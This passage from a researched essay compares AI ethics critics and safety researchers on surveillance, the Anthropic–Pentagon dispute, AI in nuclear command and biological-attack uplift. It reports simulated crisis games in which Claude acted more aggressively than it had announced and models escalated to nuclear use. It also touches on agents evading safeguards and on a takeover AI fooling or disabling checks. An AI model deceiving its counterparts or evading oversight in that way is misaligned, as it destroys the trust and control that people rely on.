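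Better software would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also make it easier for the state to track people it has no good reason to track, so improved test scores don't resolve the critics' larger complaint.

### Predictive policing and Xinjiang

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a version of one such program, PredPol, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the program would have sent officers mostly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happens. If the program sends more officers to the same streets, they will find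 more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast.

The Oakland study was a simulation. But in 2023 journalists at The Markup checked 23,631 real predictions that the company behind PredPol had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. Residents may have had extra patrols for very little benefit.

The most serious case is Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the government has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and lists people for officers to investigate. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of the police's phone app and found that the reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding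 the front door.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin the same year. According to the bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706.

The Chinese government decided to build the camps, and it might have filled them without the software. But the platform supplied names much faster than officers with paper files could have, and it did so with fairly crude rules, years before ChatGPT. A critic who thinks today's AI is stupid can therefore still fear what a government will do with it, but would find it much harder to fear a machine takeover.

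### Three things that have not happened yet

The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. An agency that wants to know who organises protests could buy phone location data that comes without names. If a phone is at one address every night and at one office every working day, those two places nearly identify its owner, and public records can supply the name. The agency could then combine the location data with the owner's purchases, posts and friends.

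Until recently, a person had to read whatever surveillance collected. Spending five minutes a day on each of 300 million people would take about three million analysts working eight-hour days. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people and still relied on a huge number of informants. A language model could do the reading instead and flag the few people an officer should look at. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical but is "trivia with AI".

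Governments already buy and link people's records. Nobody has shown that a government uses language models to read its whole population's records, but doing so would require no new invention. The models' mistakes might not deter governments, since police in Xinjiang evidently tolerated rules that treated a high electricity bill as suspicious.

The authorities in Xinjiang still needed officers willing to collect thousands of people in a week, and officers can refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In a remark quoted by the privacy site I Am Not The Product, Amodei argued that constitutional protections in the military "depend on humans who would disobey illegal orders". He has also argued that fully autonomous weapons would remove this safeguard.

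Some enforcement already works without an officer present. Chinese courts blacklist people who ignore judgments, and booking systems then refuse to sell them plane tickets. A government could use the same method to freeze a protester's bank account or lock her out of the railway station as soon as a model flagged her. Arresting her or clearing a square without officers would take more robots or armed drones than any police force has, so this forecast is less well supported than the one about records.

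AI could make dictators harder to remove. They usually lose power because crowds overwhelm the police, insiders turn on them, a foreign army defeats them, or they die and their heirs fight. A state that read everyone's records could find the organisers before a crowd formed, and one with automated forces would have less to fear from its generals. A ruler's death is harder to overcome, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do all human work could carry out the ruler's wishes indefinitely. Software can keep exact copies of its instructions, compare them, and repair any that have changed, which no line of human heirs has managed. To be safe from foreign armies as well, the regime would have to rule the world or be far stronger than everyone else.

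Each of these steps is less certain than the one before, and the last assumes AI much more capable and dependable than any that exists. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent chance, which he presented as a guess, that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

Past tyrannies either fell or changed a great deal, which is some reason to doubt that one run by machines would be permanent. Such a regime would also need people to make its chips and repair its power stations, and those people could strike or sabotage the equipment. Richards and colleagues similarly say that a rogue AI would need humans to keep it running. A dictator would escape this dependence only after automating nearly the whole economy.

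### Existential risk or present harm?

Safety researchers call this outcome lock-in, or permanent totalitarianism. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives, because humanity would have permanently lost its chance of a better future. Authoritarian power is therefore on the safety community's list of existential risks, which critics overlook when they say the community cares about killer robots instead.

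The two camps disagree about present-day surveillance mostly over what to call it. Both think that governments can abuse these tools, that AI makes the abuse cheaper, and that the law is out of date. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog many people in the safety community read, takes a relaxed view of autonomous weapons but argues that society should at least think before allowing AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans.

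The safety side's best reason for using the word "existential" is that duration matters. The grandchildren of people who suffer under a forty-year tyranny may be free, but if a tyranny can never end, every later generation suffers too. That would justify large sacrifices to keep some way of removing rulers, such as soldiers who can refuse orders, even if a permanent regime is unlikely. A programme that only corrects today's errors could miss this risk. For example, an audit that made face recognition equally accurate for everyone would also make it more useful to a would-be dictator.

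Critics can answer that a permanent police state would have to grow out of practices that courts and parliaments can stop now, without first agreeing about superintelligence. Richards and colleagues argue that work on present concerns can also "contravene longer-term existential risks". Prioritizing surveillance because it could become permanent is also morally troubling, since it can make the internment of 15,683 people in a week look like a warning about something worse, when it was already a disaster for them.

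The underlying factual disagreement is over whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent. To do without officials, a regime would need machines that can handle situations nobody planned for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks generative AI can't do this and that its fabrications are inherent in how it works. If she is right, AI can make a dictatorship crueller but not permanent. Her doubt applies more to robot police than to software that sorts records, because a state may accept such software being wrong about many people.

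### Anthropic's two refusals

In 2026 this argument became a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic, which had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 as a subcontractor of the data analytics firm Palantir. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Anthropic came to suspect that its AI had been used in the American attack on Venezuela on 3 January 2026. That month Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms forbade two such uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

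Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February and gave different reasons for his two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and said they "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He also supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so his refusal gave people outside the United States much less protection.

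Common Dreams reported that, hours before Amodei published his refusal, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Tapping everyone's phones without a warrant is illegal, but buying everyone's location data and having a model analyse it may be legal. If so, a contract that allows any lawful use would allow it.

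On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for any lawful purpose but said it would install technical guardrails. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) judged that these guardrails could not prevent mass surveillance, and Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that the deal did not explicitly bar the analysis of purchased data. OpenAI amended the deal three days later, and Sam Altman admitted that the rush had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

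Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had said that the government reserved this label for adversaries and had never applied it to an American company.

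Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote in her order that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", Fortune (2026) reported. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, and the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block authorized uses, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

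Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the judges to agree because the full court has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

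### What the critics said about Anthropic

EFF urged Anthropic to hold firm on both refusals, but AI ethics critics were much less friendly to the company. On 8 March Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2026) wrote in *Let's Be Evil* that "Anthropic is no hero here". They pointed to reports that the military had used Claude in targeting for the attacks on Iran and on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They also objected to the company's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI safety work. They accused its followers of caring about robot rights and the end of the world "instead of who is actually being harmed".

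They agreed with the writer Naomi Klein that military contracts are a "bailout" for an industry that can't make enough money from consumers. This fits OpenAI's hurry to sign better than Anthropic's decision to give up its contract. Refusing can still be good for business. Claude overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* (2026). The technology writer Anil Dash (2026) thought people should welcome Anthropic's refusal but treat it as the minimum, and noted that a company may have many reasons not to sell to the Pentagon.

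Khlaaf called the company's position "safety theater". She argued that if its models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, they are too unreliable to recommend targets to an officer, who may accept bad recommendations because of automation bias. Amodei could reply that an officer who catches even some of the errors is better than none. But he would have to show that officers do catch them, and the speed of targeting in Gaza is a reason to doubt it.

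Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, blamed Anthropic for exaggerating what its products could do. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei. She wants the government to ban generative AI from controlling any weapon because it makes too many mistakes, and she doesn't think it is clever enough to go rogue.

These critics attacked Anthropic's motives, customers and other beliefs, but they didn't call its warning about surveillance science fiction, even though Amodei was partly describing something that hadn't happened yet. Evidently they don't reject a warning just because they distrust the person giving it. Some lawyers thought the company's motives were irrelevant anyway. In *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU wanted Congress to step in because a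 law would bind every supplier, whereas the Pentagon had needed only a few hours to find a replacement for Anthropic.

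## Mass death from unreliable systems in nuclear command and infrastructure

Khlaaf and Cummings think generative AI makes too many mistakes to choose targets. Several critics who reject the idea of an AI takeover say the same mistakes in nuclear forces could kill far more people than any drone could. They accept that AI could cause mass death if people put a faulty system in charge of something dangerous.

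### Millions of deaths without superintelligence

In their 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues dismissed rogue superintelligence as extremely unlikely, but wrote that AI could accidentally kill many people, "potentially even millions". Their example is AI in a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They think a flawed, fairly stupid system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one. They point to *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war, in which the Soviet doomsday machine is just a list of conditions stored on tape.

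They argue against the risk of extinction on the grounds that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They think none of this applies to today's AI. They concede that a superintelligent system in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but add that such weapons would be dangerous "with or without" superintelligence.

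Bender and Hanna have similar fears about nuclear weapons. In *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 recorded in February with Naomi Klein, they discussed GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform that gives military staff Google's Gemini model. Bender said the government was embedding "random text generators" in crucial military systems, and that everyone else had to hope the people closest to the launch systems knew better. Klein said that glitchy technology combined with the deadliest weapons was the dystopia she had feared most.

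Nobody on the podcast showed that such cords exist. According to the press release they read aloud, the Pentagon had certified GenAI.mil for unclassified information, so staff presumably use it for office work rather than launch orders. The fear is therefore a forecast about where the military's enthusiasm for chatbots will lead.

### From a false warning to a launch

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors at Hugging Face (2025), cites a near miss from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared the report with other warning systems.

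AI could make such an accident harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, expects AI to enter American nuclear forces first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. A sensor program might mistake a satellite launch for a missile, and a language model summarising the incoming reports might then add a false radar confirmation. This would be particularly dangerous because an officer would believe that two sources agreed when there was only one, which would defeat the check that worked in 1980.

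The officer may have very little time to find out. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, which can leave leaders only minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In other crises they may have days or weeks.

The officer may also trust the machine too much. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time, so better software can make this worse. But every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, which gives experienced officers a good reason to hesitate.

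If the people who receive the warning don't hesitate, they may put bombers in the air or move missiles. The other country will respond to what looks like preparation for an attack, and its response will seem to confirm the original warning. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the mistake can't be reversed the way police can release a man they arrested because of a false match.

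This sequence still needs people to believe the machine and act on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people won't let AI decide whether to launch. Armed forces are buying a lot of AI, but not for nuclear decisions, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing than others to share their power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. These are good reasons to doubt that a computer will launch missiles by itself. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the risk of a false report, because a president with sole authority still relies on officers and screens for information.

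### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He ran 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and notified only that model.

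In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind designed for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

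Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but a simulated accident escalated its choice to all-out war. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had just described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

Payne's games were artificial. A model that was behind at the deadline lost for good, which rewarded desperate gambles. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. He also had no human players for comparison.

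A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the answers about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8 to 22 percent of the time.

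Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. The rest probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent that retaliated and only one side could win.

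Jensen and colleagues found inconsistencies that should worry anyone who wants a model's advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models answer less predictably, which users could turn down. But consistent advice isn't necessarily safe, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. The models couldn't ask for more information or consult allies, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

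The language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a board game in which launching nuclear weapons was always the best move. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a launch far less often in Japanese than in English.

In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time in minor disputes, which built trust, but once the stakes rose it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Bender's description of random text generators doesn't cover this pattern, though it might well seem right to a general who got a different answer each time he asked. An army that guarded only against random errors would be poorly prepared for a system that behaved as Claude did.

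### Safety documents for nuclear power plants

Researchers connected with the AI Now Institute have similar worries about civilian nuclear power. Technology companies want more electricity for their data centres, and Microsoft, Westinghouse and others have proposed using language models to draft the documents a nuclear plant needs for its licence. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, object that these companies misunderstand what licensing is for. In Britain, for example, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a plant is acceptably safe. Writing it makes them think through how the plant could fail. If a model writes the safety case, the company may have the document without understanding those possible failures.

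A model could also write a convincing safety case that contains a subtle mistake, such as a wrong radiation limit. A reviewer who trusts the text may miss it, and engineers may then build the mistake into the plant. Guerra and Khlaaf warn of "catastrophic and cascading consequences". They cite NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. They also fear that an attacker could corrupt a model so that it makes an unsafe plant look safe, or use it to extract nuclear secrets. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* proposes a federal ban.

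Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence about accuracy is weaker. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, but OpenAI had deliberately collected questions its models found hard, and both models are now old. The score is poor evidence of how often a newer model would get a radiation limit wrong when given the plant's own documents. Still, the companies that sell these tools ought to measure that error rate before a regulator relies on the tools.

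Other specialists share some of the concern. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes how AI could cause unexpected kinds of failure and weaken the skills of operators and regulators. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* covers an international project whose participants saw considerable value in AI that monitors plants in real time. But they thought that explainability didn't guarantee a system was good enough where an error could do serious harm.

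A nuclear plant accident would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear war. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that radiation from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear plant accident so far, could eventually kill up to 4,000 people.

### Size and probability

These critics accept that AI could kill millions, so they can't be rejecting AI takeover simply because the death toll is too large to believe.

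Richards and colleagues say that probability matters too. They compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinitely bad hell outweighs everything else. In practice, they say, governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is improbable.

But extinction can be worth worrying about even if we don't treat it as infinitely bad. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call existential risks speculative, and they want AI in defence and critical infrastructure to meet the kind of safety standards engineers developed for nuclear power. They admire Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 that AI kills everybody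 would put each person at the same risk. Hubinger's estimate of that chance, more than 10 percent within a decade, works out at roughly 1 percent a year, about a hundred times Starr's limit.

Critics can answer that Starr's method begins with known causes and effects, whereas Hubinger's number is a guess. The objection is reasonable, but there are also no statistics on how often language models help start nuclear wars, because it has never happened.

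### Can people simply refuse to install it?

A critic may reply that the nuclear warnings are different because they concern what people do. Someone has to connect the model to the warning system, and a government can refuse to allow it. Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command. Such a rule would help whether the AI was incompetent or highly capable, and the safety community also works on this problem. For example, the Future of Life Institute was a partner in the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

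People also build and deploy the AI in takeover stories, usually for money or military advantage, so human deployment doesn't distinguish takeover from the danger of unreliable systems. And if a faulty system draws its owners into a war they didn't want and can't stop, they have lost control of the system. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent able to write and run its own code might get around its safeguards, and they name missile systems as a place where this could kill people. Mitchell co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, so at least one prominent AI ethics critic takes a form of loss of control seriously.

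A better reason for treating AI takeover differently is that a fault doesn't adapt. In 1980 people caught the false alarm because the fault in one system didn't mislead the others. An AI system trying to take over would have to notice such checks, fool or disable them, and keep outwitting people for a long time. A critic can consistently fear a faulty launch computer and doubt that any machine will do all that.

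The reply also depends on people refusing dangerous deployments when they have the chance. Richards and colleagues count on "natural checkpoints" at which humans could step in before AI threatened the species. But Bender, Hanna and Klein say the Pentagon is hurrying to put commercial chatbots on every desktop in the name of a race with China. If they are right, the checkpoints offer much less protection against faulty or rogue systems than Richards and colleagues suppose.

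## Biological attack with AI help: a risk on which critics divide

In a biological attack with AI help, someone who wanted to kill a great many people would spread a disease, using an AI system to help with the planning or the laboratory work. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available tools, such as a search engine, would provide. Critics who say that the danger lies in people rather than machines disagree about this risk, even though the attacker would be human. Some accept it readily, while others think the fear is speculative and distracts from worse things.

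The heads of AI companies seem to fear an AI-assisted biological attack more than any other risk. Axios reporters ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and nearly all name a killer pathogen, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", as quoted in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). In June, he, Altman, Hassabis and the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter asking for more safeguards.

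Axios also cites a survey in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if people tried to prevent it. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate also covers non-biological weapons, and an attack could count because of financial damage alone, so the figure is little help in estimating the chance of a deadly AI-assisted biological attack.

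### From intent to release

An attacker has to want mass death, learn what to make and how, get the materials, do the laboratory work successfully, and release the result so that it spreads. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, call such a sequence a "biorisk chain". They complain that researchers have mostly studied one early part, access to information.

People who worry that language models could aid a biological attack think the models help mainly with knowledge, and to some extent with laboratory skill. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists help with searching the literature, reasoning through procedures and troubleshooting. The NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, separates this from the danger that AI might also help people design diseases worse than anything in nature, which would raise the limit on how much harm an attack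 could do.

Skeptics reply that laboratory skill is the bottleneck. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily get it from a text. A beginner may read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Past attacks partly support this view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

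An example with made-up numbers shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 20 percent chance of learning what he needs, a 20 percent chance of getting the materials, a 5 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20 percent chance of releasing the disease effectively. His overall chance is 1 in 2,500. A perfect source of information would raise the first number to 100 percent, but his overall chance to only 1 in 500. That fivefold increase is still dangerous if many people try, and if a model can also coach him through the laboratory work, his chance of succeeding there rises too.

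In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to building weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult practical work, even without a chatbot. But the case is only a rough guide to biology, because chemicals don't have to be kept alive.

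Robots might also do some of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could screen customers and their orders.

### Where the critics stand

Narayanan and Kapoor, two prominent technical skeptics, accept that the risk is real. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and they think safety work should address particular dangers one at a time. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026), they wrote that society should invest in defences against "other *specific* risks, such as biorisk and risks from military AI".

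A year earlier Kapoor had sounded more doubtful. He co-wrote the review by Peppin and colleagues with twelve others, including two researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society. They presented it at FAccT, the conference where *Stochastic Parrots* had appeared, and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". They didn't rule out danger from later models and asked for better tests.

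Kapoor's two positions are compatible, since it can make sense to prepare for a danger that current models don't yet pose. He and Narayanan admitted in 2026 that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, which gives them a reason not to wait for conclusive evidence in biology.

The AI Now Institute is much less sympathetic. Khlaaf and colleagues called the focus on such weapons "hypothetical" in 2024, and also objected to the policies it had produced. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump's administration has since rescinded the order. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that these rules relied on an "unproven hypothesis" that more computing power brings unforeseen abilities, that almost no existing model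 reached the thresholds, and that military models already in use therefore escaped scrutiny. These are good objections to the thresholds, but they leave open whether a model could help a terrorist.

Khlaaf makes a more direct argument about nuclear weapons in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, where she says the company's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear bomb is security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter that stops Claude from revealing nuclear secrets achieves nothing if Claude never saw any. The argument is weaker for biology, because governments classify bomb designs while biologists publish most of their methods.

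Bender has mostly treated the subject as a joke. In June 2024 she and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib discussed a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for dangerous abilities in *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, an episode of the podcast she hosts with Hanna. One category in the paper covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google had published only a preliminary plan for testing it. Alkhatib called this category "the fundraising thing" and ridiculed the idea that a language model would help someone build a nuclear bomb more than "literally any book". Bender added that any information system that actually worked would help as much.

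Alkhatib's joke contains a testable claim, that AI gives no added help with a biological attack. The claim is about how useful the machine is, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine has intentions.

Hanna and Bender came back to existential risk in May 2026, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, with the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal. Maréchal complained that people who fear AI takeover blame the AI, whereas "the problem here is people". Bender remarked that plenty of viruses and bacteria "can take us out", meaning that a species needn't be clever to be deadly. Together, these remarks come close to describing a biological attack, but the three were arguing against superintelligence and didn't connect them.

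Marcus's view is harder to establish. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that scenarios in which AI takes over the world weren't impossible but weren't "our pressing concerns", and that companies talk about them to avoid dealing with disinformation, discrimination and theft of artists' work. Someone could hold this view of takeover scenarios and still worry about terrorists using AI to plan a biological attack.

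### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

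The five tasks used a harmless virus to imitate parts of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

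Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even hindered people slightly, but it probably didn't triple their chances of success.

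This supports the skeptics less than it first seems to. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, turned out to be fairly easy even without AI. People had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are mistakes of knowledge and reasoning, which a better model could avoid.

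So few people finished the trial's central tasks that it was also too small to show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish them. At the actual completion rates, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological requests, likewise notes that the high failure rate in both groups limited the trial's power.

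The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the trial may overstate what an attacker could do. But the models are now old, and newer ones might help more. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

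### Tests on paper and company thresholds

AI helps novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave people eight sets of such problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This fits the skeptics' view that there is a bottleneck, but it counts against Alkhatib's claim that a book would do as well.

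The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises research by Anthropic in which biologists with doctorates did better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and the effect grew with each generation of models. If that is right, trials with novices study the wrong people, because the attacker to worry about may be a disgruntled graduate student.

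Most of the earlier evidence was about planning too. Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. In the first, small groups of students got worrying answers from chatbots, but nobody checked what similar students could find online without them. Studies by RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100) made that comparison and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving full statistics.

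One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of the four studies. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, carried a box of test tubes into the White House in spring 2023. The tubes held ingredients for starting a pandemic, chosen with a chatbot's help. The demonstration was effective, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do, because Casagrande was a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector.

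The newest trial shows how little such tests can prove. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported on a small planning exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices wrote plans with the help of either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the plans were scored on 14 points. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But it compared the two models only with each other, so both might have helped a good deal. It also cited the small sample and one extreme result in support of its conclusion, though both are reasons to draw no conclusion.

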